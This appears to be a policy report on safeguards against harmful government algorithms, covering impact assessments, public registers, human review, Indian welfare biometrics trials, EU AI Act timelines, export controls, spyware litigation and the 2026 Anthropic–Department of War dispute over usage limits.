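Under the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, the senior official responsible for the programme completes and releases the algorithmic impact assessment, and the department commissions its own reviewer. The answers therefore come from people who want the project to go ahead. This can work well against honest mistakes, because a team that has to describe its data may discover that the data are ten years old. It gives little protection when the team already knows about the problem.

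Compliance has been hard to determine. Western News (2024) reported that departments had published only 18 assessments five years after the directive took effect. Researchers had meanwhile used access-to-information requests, news reports and parliamentary documents to list 303 uses of AI by federal bodies, according to The Logic. These two figures do not give a compliance rate, because many of the 303 uses did not involve decisions about individuals, and the directive then covered only systems that departments had developed or bought after April 2020.

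The government did not seem to know the true compliance rate either. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *4th review of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) set a goal to "increase and verify" compliance. It proposed that a senior official sign a statement of compliance before each launch, and that the secretariat publish a yearly summary. It also proposed dropping the requirement to release source code. Existing systems had until 24 June 2026 to comply with the directive, according to *SCITUS* (2026), a study of Canadian AI rules.

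Officials can also ignore a missing assessment. The Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) examined how the province chose suppliers of software that writes up doctors' conversations with patients. The tender required assessments of security threats and privacy. Five of the 20 approved suppliers had submitted neither, and evaluators had found errors in notes written by most of the approved products. The public learned of this because Ontario has an independent auditor with access to the files. In a country without one, the same omission could easily stay hidden.

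An accurate forecast does not help if nobody has to act on it. Kenya, for example, launched its health insurance formula despite the consultants' warning. An assessment is most useful where a court will stop a system that lacks one, which is how the Kenyan identity card cases succeeded.

### Public registers of algorithms

A public register lists the systems a government uses, so that journalists, lawyers and legislators know what to ask about. Canada launched a federal register in November 2025 with entries from 42 institutions, according to the Government of Canada's *Canada launches first register of AI uses in federal government* (2025).

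*Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) analysed all 409 entries. About four-fifths of the federal government's more than 200 departments and agencies have no entry. Some of them may use no AI, but a reader cannot tell these from the ones that have not reported it. About 24% of the entries do not describe the system's data practices. Few explain how staff learn to use the system or recognise its mistakes, and many do not mention that it could be wrong.

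One entry describes a tool that the border agency uses to flag high-risk travellers and goods. The tool draws on 28 banks of personal information, more than any other system in the register. The entry is valuable to journalists, who would otherwise have to discover that the tool exists. It is much less useful to a traveller whom the tool wrongly flags, because the fields that Das and colleagues list include the system's purpose, data sources and supplier, but no error rate or way to appeal.

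An incomplete register can also mislead people, because they may assume that unlisted systems do not exist. Outsiders know how incomplete the Dutch register is only because the national audit office did its own count. A government that misuses a system has a reason to leave it out, and secrecy rules often make this legal. Under Article 49 of the EU's AI Act, for example, entries on law enforcement, migration and border control go into a section of the EU database that the public cannot see.

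### Human review

Many laws require an official to check a computer's result before it affects anyone. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) examined 41 such policies and concluded that people are mostly unable to do the required checks. Green argues that the policies can make matters worse, because they make a faulty system look safe and shift the blame to front-line staff.

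Experiments give some support to this view. *Automation Bias* (Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt, 2012) reviewed studies of decision software, mostly in medicine, and found that wrong advice from the software raised the risk of a wrong decision by 26% compared with no advice. *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is a broader review, covering 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone. Combining them tended to improve results where people alone outperformed the AI, and to worsen results where the AI alone did better.

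Reviewers are most useful when they have information the software lacks, as staff at the Pennsylvania child welfare hotline did. For example, a caseworker who has visited a family's home can correct a formula's prediction of the family's income based on the home's roof.

The executive can make human review ineffective without changing the law, by giving officials too many files. An official who must clear 80 files in an eight-hour day has six minutes for each, and will approve most of them. Outsiders see a signature on every decision and cannot tell whether anyone read the file. An agency that wanted to check could add some deliberately wrong results to the queue and count how many its staff caught. The Canadian review proposed the simpler step of recording complaints and every case in which an official overruled the system, then using these records to find faults.

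### Notice, reasons and appeals

A useful notice gives a reason that the recipient can check. A family told "Our records show a car with this number plate in your name" can prove that the car belongs to someone else, whereas "Your income is too high" leaves them arguing about income in general. Bismillah Bee in Telangana needed a charity's help to learn this kind of detail about her case. Specific reasons also help advisers spot the same fault in many letters.

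Giving notice costs little and works even if most recipients don't act on it. But it does not stop officials from finding another reason to refuse, as they did in Bee's case.

Appeals put the burden on the person who has just lost money, and few poor people appeal. *High Rates of Prior Authorization Denials by Some Plans* (inspector general of the US health department, 2023) covers private insurers that run Medicaid for the states. Patients or their doctors appealed about 11% of the insurers' refusals to approve treatment in advance, and the insurers reversed a little over a third of those. Appeals therefore overturned about 40 of every 1,000 refusals. People who appealed probably had stronger cases than average, so the share of wrong refusals among the rest may have been lower than a third.

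Complaints are rarer still in India's subsidised food system, the one from which Telangana removed families. *Improving Last-Mile Service Delivery Using Phone-Based Monitoring* (Muralidharan, Niehaus and colleagues, 2021) cites government figures showing 8,292 registered complaints between 2012 and 2016. Hundreds of millions of people use the system, and if the number is 500 million, that is about one complaint for every 60,000 people. Yet by one estimate, 32% of the food never reached the people it was meant for. The paper suggests that people may not expect complaining to help.

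Telangana's experience supports this explanation. When the state had to check its cancelled food cards in 2022, it received about 60 times as many applications as there were complaints registered in the whole country over those earlier years. The comparison is rough, because a cancelled card is a more serious loss than a short ration, but it shows that few complaints are very weak evidence that a system works.

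Appeals correct more errors when a successful one leads the agency to check similar cases. A rule requiring such checks would have made the Australian tribunals' rulings against Robodebt far more useful, but only if the agency had been willing to search its files.

### Duties on public bodies under the EU AI Act

The AI Act makes several of these procedures compulsory in the European Union, but its main duties do not yet apply. These duties cover "high-risk" systems, including software that helps decide who gets public benefits and many police uses. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but in July 2026 *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them by 16 months because technical standards and national supervisory authorities were not ready.

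| Date | What applies to public bodies |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on certain uses, including most live facial recognition by police in public places, with exceptions |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties for high-risk systems in areas such as benefits, policing and migration |
| 2 August 2030 | The same duties for systems already in use before December 2027, unless a significant change of design brings them in earlier |

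The postponed duties include one in the European Commission's *Article 27*, which requires public bodies to assess a system's effect on fundamental rights before they first use it. This duty covers nearly all the listed high-risk uses except critical infrastructure, according to the law firm Freshfields. Public bodies must also tell people when they use high-risk AI in decisions about them, according to another firm, Taylor Wessing.

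A welfare agency that launches a system in January 2027 and leaves its design unchanged could use it for 43 months before these duties apply. By comparison, Robodebt ran for 52 months. European data protection and administrative law still cover the agency in the meantime, but data protection law did not stop the Dutch tax authority from using nationality in its risk model for years.

The July regulation also changed how equality bodies and other rights watchdogs get documents that agencies and suppliers must keep under the Act. Watchdogs now ask the national market surveillance authority, which enforces the Act and must obtain the documents without undue delay. This may be only a formality in most member states. But where the executive controls the authority, the change gives the government another way to block requests, although watchdogs keep any powers they have under other laws to demand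 information directly.

Another change may help agencies find errors. Suppliers and the public bodies that use their systems are now allowed to process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, where this is strictly necessary to detect bias. The provision does not require the public bodies to look for bias, so it will mostly help agencies that already want to look for it.

### Copying institutions from other countries

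The EU's rules are likely to become a model for other countries, as its data protection law did. *Economic Development, Legality, and the Transplant Effect* (Berkowitz, Pistor and Richard, 2003) studied how well copied law works. It compared 49 countries, some of which had developed their formal legal systems internally while others had taken them from abroad. It measured success by legality, meaning how effective legal institutions are in practice.

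How a country received foreign law mattered more than whether the law was English, French, German or Scandinavian. Legality was higher where the country had adapted the law to local conditions, or where people already knew its basic principles. The proposed explanation is that citizens will not bring cases under a rule if they do not understand it or see a purpose in it, so judges and lawyers will get little practice in applying it. The evidence is a set of correlations across a small number of countries. Many of them received their law through colonisation, so other effects of colonial rule may explain part of the result.

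Andrews, Pritchett and Woolcock (2017), in *Building State Capability*, describe a different danger, which they call isomorphic mimicry. An organisation copies the appearance of a successful one without doing what made it successful. Donors and foreign governments reward this because they can see a new law or agency more easily than they can see whether it changes anything. *Building State Capability* recommends starting with a specific local problem, trying small solutions and keeping what works.

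#### Data protection authorities under dominant executives

Hungary's experience is hard to reconcile with the theory that copied law works when people are familiar with its principles. The country had an independent data protection commissioner from 1995, so its lawyers and officials knew the principles well. In 2012 the government replaced the commissioner with a new authority before the commissioner's term ended. The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in *Commission v Hungary* (2014) that ending the term early had broken EU law. In 2022 the new authority examined the government's use of Pegasus spyware and found nothing unlawful. That conclusion may have been correct under Hungary's permissive surveillance law, but outsiders could not check the secret files it relied on.

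Russia's data protection regulator, Roskomnadzor, also blocks websites for the state. In 2016 it used data protection law to block LinkedIn, after a court found that the company had not stored Russian users' data in Russia. The copied institution gave the executive a new power over companies. Uganda's data protection office belongs to the state's information technology authority, but in 2025 it found that Google had failed to register as the law required. A regulator inside the executive can therefore still act against a powerful company.

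These examples are too few to measure how often data protection authorities fail, but they suggest that such authorities can do part of their job where accountability institutions are weak. A dominant executive loses little when a regulator disciplines a foreign company, and may gain some popularity, but it has much more to lose from an investigation of its own police. The inaction of Georgia's abolished authority fits this pattern.

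Mimicry explains these cases better than unfamiliarity does, but it is easy to apply in hindsight to any institution that disappoints. A fairer test, applied in advance, is whether an authority has ever ruled against the executive on something the executive cared about, and whether the executive obeyed. A new authority has no such record, so its founding law should not count as a safeguard for a surveillance system that starts at the same time.

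### Phoning farmers in Telangana

In 2018, Telangana's government began paying landowning farmers 4,000 rupees (about US$55) an acre before each growing season. It had no bank details for the farmers, so it printed cheques for 5.7 million of them. Agricultural officers, each responsible for about 10,000 farmers, had to hand out the cheques at one meeting in each village. A farmer who missed the meeting needed signatures from two officials to collect the cheque later.

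Muralidharan and colleagues worked with the government to test a simple form of monitoring. They randomly chose 122 of the 498 officers. The state's commissioner of agriculture told these officers by video conference that a call centre would phone at least 100 of their farmers, ask whether and when the cheques had arrived, and report the results to the officers and their supervisors. The other 376 received no such message.

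The call centre completed 22,127 interviews, averaging four minutes each. Muralidharan and colleagues measured the effect using bank records of who had cashed a cheque. The records covered all the farmers, so officers could not improve the result by helping only those with phones.

| Outcome | Without monitoring | Effect of monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| Farmer cashed the cheque before the monsoon | 69% | +2.4 percentage points |
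| Farmer ever cashed the cheque | 83% | +1.3 percentage points |

The number of farmers who never got their money fell by 7.8%. This is a modest effect, but 17,771 more farmers were paid. The calls cost 3.6 cents for each extra dollar delivered. The extra payments came to about US$1 million, so the calls cost roughly US$36,000 in total, or US$2 for each additional farmer paid. Among the quarter of farmers with the least land, the effect was about twice the average. Farmers without a listed phone seem to have gained about as much as the others.

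The officers responded to the prospect of being measured. By the time they and their supervisors saw the reports in July, farmers had already cashed 95% of the cheques they would ever cash. The government had not promised bonuses or threatened penalties. Officers may have worried about looking worse than their colleagues or being reprimanded.

The ratings were too imprecise to justify serious punishment. If 17% of an officer's farmers had not been paid, a sample of 100 could easily show anything from 10% to 24%. Muralidharan and colleagues consider the phone data good enough to identify officers who need prompting, but would want several rounds of data before using it for major personnel decisions.

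#### Why it needed no court

The commissioner already had authority over the officers and lacked only information about what they were doing, so nobody had to prove that an officer had broken the law. The payments were a prominent new programme and an election was approaching, so the government wanted the money to arrive, and a court would have added little. Muralidharan and colleagues stress that such monitoring should improve services only where there is political interest in improving them.

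Phone monitoring worked because the executive did not want to end it, but it looks fragile when judged by the three questions. The government could have ended it by cancelling the call centre's contract, and outsiders might not have noticed, because the reports went to the officers and their supervisors.

The same state government was cancelling food cards without notice during these years, and it could have checked those decisions in a similar way. If about 7.5% of the families had lost their cards wrongly, the government could have estimated that share to within about 1.6 percentage points by interviewing 1,000 randomly chosen families. Some would have needed a visit because they had no phone or because officials had to verify their answers. But even 1,000 visits would have been a small job for a state that was phoning more than 20,000 farmers, and they would have settled a dispute that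 later lasted for years. The government gained votes from paying farmers, whereas each restored food card would have cost it money.

The trial also could not reveal mistakes in the list of farmers, because the call centre phoned only people who were due a cheque. A farmer whose name was missing from the land registry would never get a call. To find wrongful exclusions, an agency has to sample the people its software has rejected.

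### Errors a government wants to find

Without strong enforcement, procedural safeguards work best against errors that embarrass a government or lose it votes or money. Phone surveys, accuracy tests before launch, and letters that give specific reasons for decisions provide a willing government with information it lacks, and none requires an independent judge. A donor could reasonably fund them in a country with weak courts, and would probably get more for its money than by funding the drafting of another data protection law.

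Procedural safeguards work less well against errors that save the government money. An agency that benefits from wrongly refusing people has little reason to phone them to check its decisions. Sending people written reasons for a refusal is the most robust safeguard here, because the agency cannot take back the evidence once the letters are out. Civic groups can also survey a random sample of households without the agency's list, though they need to contact many more people to find those whom the software refused. Both methods can expose the error, but correcting it still takes a court, an election or some other pressure.

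These procedures mostly fail against misuse. When a government uses facial recognition to punish protesters, testing and human review only help it identify them more accurately. The government can write an impact assessment that describes the system as a tool for public order, keep the police database out of the public register and choose the auditor. A notice that cameras identified someone at a rally may frighten others into staying at home. An appeal could still help the person punished, but only if the adjudicator is willing to rule that attending the rally was lawful.

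## Technical limits and enforcement from abroad

An executive that controls the auditors, regulators and appeal bodies can disable most procedural safeguards. It has less control over what its computer systems can do once they are built, and over foreign lenders, courts and companies. A determined government can still get around both technical and foreign limits, but doing so may take hours or years, depending on the limit.

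### Limits built into a system

The most durable limit is to never collect the data. The Taliban could not have seized iris scans if nobody had taken them. A later government could start collecting them, but it would have to enrol millions of people in person, which takes years and is hard to hide. The drawback is that without biometric data such as fingerprints, an agency cannot easily tell whether someone has enrolled twice.

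Agencies often collect identity data that would not solve their problem. Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar (2022), in *Integrating Biometric Authentication in India's Welfare Programs*, point out that an identity check can show that a person exists and link them to earlier transactions, but does not make a list of poor families more accurate or stop a shopkeeper from giving a family less grain than it is due. They found at least five Indian schemes that required a national identity number for benefits such as farm clinics, where it does little harm if someone attends uninvited.

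Keeping databases separate prevents the kind of profile that Telangana built from up to 30 of them. Austria does this by giving each resident a different identification number in each area of government, such as tax or health. Its system encrypts the resident's number in the population register, combines the result with a code for the area, and puts both through a one-way function, so an official holding two files cannot match them by number. Separation makes it harder to catch people who claim twice, and citizens may have to prove the same fact to several offices. A government can reverse it by ordering the authority that holds the encryption key to link the files, or by matching names and dates of birth, which introduces errors.

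Keeping footage for only a short period limits how far back the police can search. Georgian courts fined people for protests that had taken place more than two months earlier. A one-week limit would have given the police only a week to identify everyone in the footage. But a robbery victim who came forward a month later would also find the footage gone, as would a defendant it might have cleared. Lengthening the period may only require changing a setting, but that would not recover footage the police had already deleted. Records of who searched for whom should be kept much longer than the images, because investigators in Buenos Aires needed such records to expose the illegal searches.

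A system can also check a person against a template of their fingerprint or face stored on a card or phone that they keep. A reader compares a new scan with that template, and the agency learns only whether they match. Without a central collection of templates, the police have nothing to search when they want to identify a stranger in a crowd. But the agency has to replace lost cards and cannot compare a new applicant with everyone already enrolled. The enrolment office can also easily build a central collection in secret by keeping a copy of each template.

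The rule that would have helped most in the welfare cases is to keep paying until a person has confirmed that something is wrong. Suppose that a benefit is worth b a month and that a share w of the software's flags is mistaken. For every month of support the rule preserves for an eligible family, the agency also pays

b × (1 − w)/w

to families who are not eligible. With a benefit of €500 and 30% of flags mistaken, that is about €1,170. If only 10% are mistaken it is €4,500, so the rule costs least where the software is worst. It also gives the agency a reason to check quickly, since it bears the cost of delay. A government that wants the savings can repeal the rule or tell officials to confirm every flag without looking, but families would notice as soon as the money stopped.

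### Fingerprint checks in two Indian states

Trials in two Indian states help show how much such details matter. Andhra Pradesh and Jharkhand both introduced fingerprint checks in large welfare programmes, and the same three economists ran a randomised trial in each. They compared what the government paid out with what households said they had received. The gap, called leakage, is mostly theft by intermediaries.

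The biometric payment cards that reduced theft in Andhra Pradesh went to pensioners and workers in the public employment scheme. Staff hired by banks checked fingerprints and paid out cash in the villages. Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar (2016) randomised the order in which 157 subdistricts got the system. Workers' earnings from the scheme rose by 24% while government spending stayed the same, because officials found it harder to claim wages for work that nobody had done. Workers also got their money six to ten days sooner.

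The Indian state of Jharkhand sells subsidised grain through private dealers. In *Identity Verification Standards in Welfare Programs*, Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar (2020) studied the state's introduction of fingerprint readers across 132 subdistricts. The new system required families to link their ration cards to Aadhaar, India's biometric identity number, and to have a member scan a finger at every purchase.

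| | Andhra Pradesh | Jharkhand |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit | Wages and pensions | Subsidised grain |
| Speed | About half of payments after two years | About nine in ten households after six months |
| If the check failed | Local officials could approve payment | Password sent by text message; no effective manual override |
| Leakage | Wages: from 31% to 18%. Pensions: down by 47% | About 20%, unchanged by the check alone; fell when the state cut deliveries |
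| Loss of access | None found | 1.5 to 2 million people at some point |
| Who kept the savings | Workers and pensioners | Mainly the government |

The check alone did little in Jharkhand because at most 3% of the registered beneficiaries were fake. Most of the missing grain belonged to real families who could not collect it, and a dealer could still take a customer's fingerprint and hand over less than the full ration. Among the 23% of households that had not yet linked their cards, the chance of getting no rice or wheat in a given month rose by 10 percentage points. These households were poorer and less educated than the rest.

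Leakage fell in July 2017, when the state began using the electronic records to reduce its deliveries. It subtracted all the grain a dealer should still have had in stock, including grain from earlier months. Suppose a dealer received 1,000 kilograms a month and recorded sales of 950. After eleven months, the records would show 550 kilograms in stock, and the state would deliver only 450. If the dealer had already sold the missing grain on the black market, customers received less.

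The trial happened to test this, because some areas had used the readers for two months and others for eleven. In the two-month areas, the value of deliveries fell by 19%, and legitimate customers bore 22% of the cut. In the eleven-month areas, it fell by 37%, and customers bore 34% of the cut. Customers therefore lost grain worth about 4% of earlier deliveries in the two-month areas and 13% in the eleven-month areas. Protests from dealers and customers made the state suspend the policy after four months, and it introduced a revised version the following year. Muralidharan and colleagues estimate that ignoring the old stock would have removed about three-quarters of the leakage without hurting customers. This is an extrapolation, since the state counted old stock in every area.

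Jean Drèze, an economist whose survey in Jharkhand had found "pain without gain", thinks this account is too favorable to the reform. He and his co-authors argue in *Balancing corruption and exclusion* that the short-lived cut in deliveries does not change that conclusion. The trial's figures give this some support, because about half of the cut over the four months came out of customers' rations.

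Muralidharan and colleagues attribute the difference between the states mainly to political priorities. Andhra Pradesh wanted to improve the service, so it moved slowly, never made the card compulsory and was generous with overrides. Jharkhand wanted to save money quickly. Low administrative capacity is a poor explanation, since Jharkhand installed its machines faster. But two states are too few to settle the question, and the type of benefit may also matter, since stealing part of a grain ration is easier than stealing from a wage a bank pays directly. VoxDev's *Smartcards for smarter payments* cautions that Andhra Pradesh put unusual political effort into the project and that other states might struggle to copy it.

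Complaints misled the leaders of both states. In Andhra Pradesh, local officials who had lost their cut publicised every malfunction, and the government nearly scrapped a system that about nine in ten users preferred. In Jharkhand, officials assumed that activists were exaggerating a few sad cases. An override for failed checks would have protected the poorest families without anyone having to prove how common the failures were, but a government can withdraw an override as easily as it grants one.

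### Pressure from other countries

#### Export controls and sanctions

An export control restricts the supplier, so it does not need the buying government's cooperation. The United States keeps an Entity List of foreign organisations that American companies may not supply with controlled technology without a licence. In 2019 it added Dahua, Hikvision and several Chinese facial recognition firms over the repression of Muslims in Xinjiang. In 2021 it added the spyware makers NSO Group and Candiru.

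A listing makes it harder for a firm to buy parts and borrow money, but does not forbid it to sell. NSO struggled with its debts after it was listed. Georgia bought Dahua cameras years after Dahua's listing, and its police kept updating software from a sanctioned Russian company. Candiru's spyware was still being used against journalists in 2026. The European Union requires a licence for some surveillance exports that are not on its control list but may serve internal repression. That rule covers only equipment designed for covert surveillance, which excludes many ordinary cameras. Neither the listings nor the EU rule binds a Chinese exporter that needs no American or European parts.

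#### Lenders' conditions

A development bank can withhold the next instalment of a loan without a ruling from a local court. The World Bank and its partners made a data protection law a condition for releasing part of the money for Nigeria's digital identity project, and Nigeria passed one in 2023. Such a condition can produce a law that nobody obeys, and a bank has less influence once it has paid out the loan or if the government can borrow elsewhere. The World Bank stopped new lending to Uganda in August 2023 over a harsh law against homosexuality. It resumed lending in 2025, with measures to protect people in its own projects, although the law was still in force.

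Lenders can also spread risky methods. The World Bank has long promoted proxy means tests, which tend to overestimate the income of the poorest. It helped pay for Takaful, a cash programme in Jordan that ranks households by 57 indicators, and Human Rights Watch reported in 2023 that the ranking excluded people in need. The bank argues that a fixed budget does more good if it goes to poorer families, which is reasonable where the formula works and people can appeal. A lender that asks for such a formula could also make its funding conditional on a survey of the families the formula rejects.

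#### Regional courts and the Council of Europe convention

No single government can control a regional human rights court through appointments, but the court depends on the government it rules against to carry out its judgments. Russia ignored the Glukhin judgment on facial recognition. Hungary remained a member of the European system but did little about a 2016 judgment by the European Court of Human Rights, which found that Hungarian law let a minister approve secret surveillance without enough independent control. Hungary had not fixed this when it began using Pegasus spyware. Governments can also restrict access to a court. Rwanda, Tanzania, Benin and Côte d'Ivoire have withdrawn individuals' right to sue them directly at the African Court on Human and Peoples' Rights.

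The Council of Europe's convention, the first binding international treaty on AI, opened for signature in September 2024. Georgia signed on the first day, less than three months before its police began beating protesters. The convention requires governments to assess the risks of their AI systems, tell people when a system significantly affects their rights, and give them an effective way to complain. States may exempt activities that protect national security. The convention creates no court, and its members report to a conference of all the parties. It takes effect after five signatories ratify it, including at least three members of the Council of Europe, and too few had done so by the end of 2025.

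#### Suing the spyware makers

Victims of spyware usually cannot sue the government that used it, because courts in other countries tend to grant foreign states immunity. In 2019 WhatsApp instead sued the supplier, NSO, accusing it of using WhatsApp's servers to attack about 1,400 devices. American courts rejected NSO's claim that it shared its government customers' immunity, and a judge found the company liable in December 2024, partly because it had failed to hand over its source code. In May 2025 a jury awarded WhatsApp about US$167 million in punitive damages and US$445,000 in compensation.

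In October 2025 the judge cut the punitive damages to about US$4 million, or nine times the compensation, and permanently barred NSO from targeting WhatsApp. NSO appealed. The reduced award comes to roughly US$3,200 per device, which a government customer could easily cover by paying a higher price. The injunction may matter more, though it protects only one app. Pegasus infections in Serbia in 2026 show that the product is still used despite the lawsuit.

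WhatsApp could afford six years of litigation against NSO, but few victims can. Even Apple dropped its case against the company in 2024, saying the lawsuit might expose its security methods. An American judge dismissed a case brought by journalists from El Salvador's *El Faro*, whose phones Pegasus had infected, because the judge thought it belonged elsewhere. An appeals court revived the case in July 2025.

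### Suppliers' terms and the Anthropic dispute

A supplier can set its own limits on use before it sells. In 2026 the US Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, tried to make the AI company Anthropic drop two of them. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024. Anthropic's terms for the department allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

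In late 2025 the department asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses". The company dropped most of its remaining restrictions but kept these two. On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk, or perhaps compel it to provide Claude under a law meant for essential industries. Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that military contractors could not do any business with it.

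#### The case for each side

Anthropic's chief executive gave the company's reasons in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026). He wrote that current AI is too unreliable for weapons that choose and attack targets without a person. He also argued that the law has not caught up with AI surveillance. Agencies may buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI can assemble them into a picture of anyone's life. A ban on unlawful uses would therefore not cover this surveillance. He accepted that the department could choose another supplier and offered to help with the change.

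Hegseth replied that the company was trying to "seize veto power" over military decisions, which belong to the president and the American people. The department also had a practical worry, as one of its under secretaries said Anthropic had proposed that officials call the company in real time if they needed an exception. Writing for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the administration, Thayer (2026) similarly argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that when a supplier reserves control over lawful uses, the military can't be sure what it can rely on.

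#### What the courts decided

The government used two different laws against Anthropic, so the company sued in two courts. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin in California ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. She found that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its public criticism and had given it no chance to respond beforehand. She noted that the day after the formal designation, the under secretary had written that the two sides were "very close" to a contract, which is hard to reconcile with a fear of sabotage.

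On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the designation under the other law. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department had "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might alter Claude to stop it from performing tasks the department considered authorised. *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the Pentagon could therefore keep removing Claude and barring it from defence work. At a hearing in May, Judge Neomi Rao had called the technology "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. In the California case, the government conceded that Claude was no riskier in this respect than any other such model.

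On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). It argues that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The court had not answered by 20 November, when Morse predicted that it would probably agree (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026).

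#### Should a company limit an elected government?

Hegseth told Anthropic that he had many other vendors, so the company's refusal to sell one product for two purposes leaves the government free to pursue both. If the government had no other supplier, there would be a very strong objection that nobody elected Anthropic to decide how much surveillance Americans should accept, and that voters can remove a president but not a chief executive. Even then, elections would not settle the matter, since courts and parliaments exist partly to restrain elected governments. A supplier that refuses is in much the same position as an official who declines to carry out an order, except that the official may face prison for obeying an unlawful order.

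The lack of democratic control over such limits is a better reason not to rely on them. A company can drop them when its owners change or it needs the money, and no citizen can make it keep them. Anthropic's surveillance limit also protects only Americans, not the people in other countries whom the same agencies watch.

Judge Lin wrote that the department may buy from whomever it likes, but may not use a security label to punish a critic. Few suppliers will refuse a government if they expect to lose their other customers for it. Anthropic could at least ask independent judges for protection. A software company in Georgia or Russia that refused its own interior ministry would have much less hope of getting that protection, so the limits suppliers set are weakest against governments that control the suppliers' home courts.

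### How governments get round outside limits

Anthropic's limits existed only in the contract. The company could not see what the department asked Claude to do, and it could not alter or switch off the model after delivering it. A breach would have become known only if someone inside the government had revealed it. The contract would then have given Anthropic grounds to object, but only after the surveillance had taken place.

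A government can also change suppliers. OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon on the day of the ban. Switching takes time and money, particularly where staff have built other software around a model, but it gets easier as more companies offer similar products. Refusals work best when every capable supplier refuses, but each can profit by accepting when the others refuse.

Models that anyone can download weaken these limits further. A licence may forbid mass surveillance, but the developer cannot see who runs a copy or take it back, and a foreign ministry has little to fear from a breach of contract claim. Much surveillance, such as matching protesters' faces in Georgia, does not need an advanced model anyway.

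Outside pressure depends on what the government applying it wants. In 2024 the US Treasury sanctioned people linked to Intellexa, the group behind the Predator spyware, and in December 2025 it lifted the sanctions on three of them. Immigration and Customs Enforcement revived a contract with Paragon in 2025, the same year researchers found the company's spyware on journalists' phones. The United States also used its sanctions power that year against judges of the International Criminal Court, who can lose access to banks and online services as a result.
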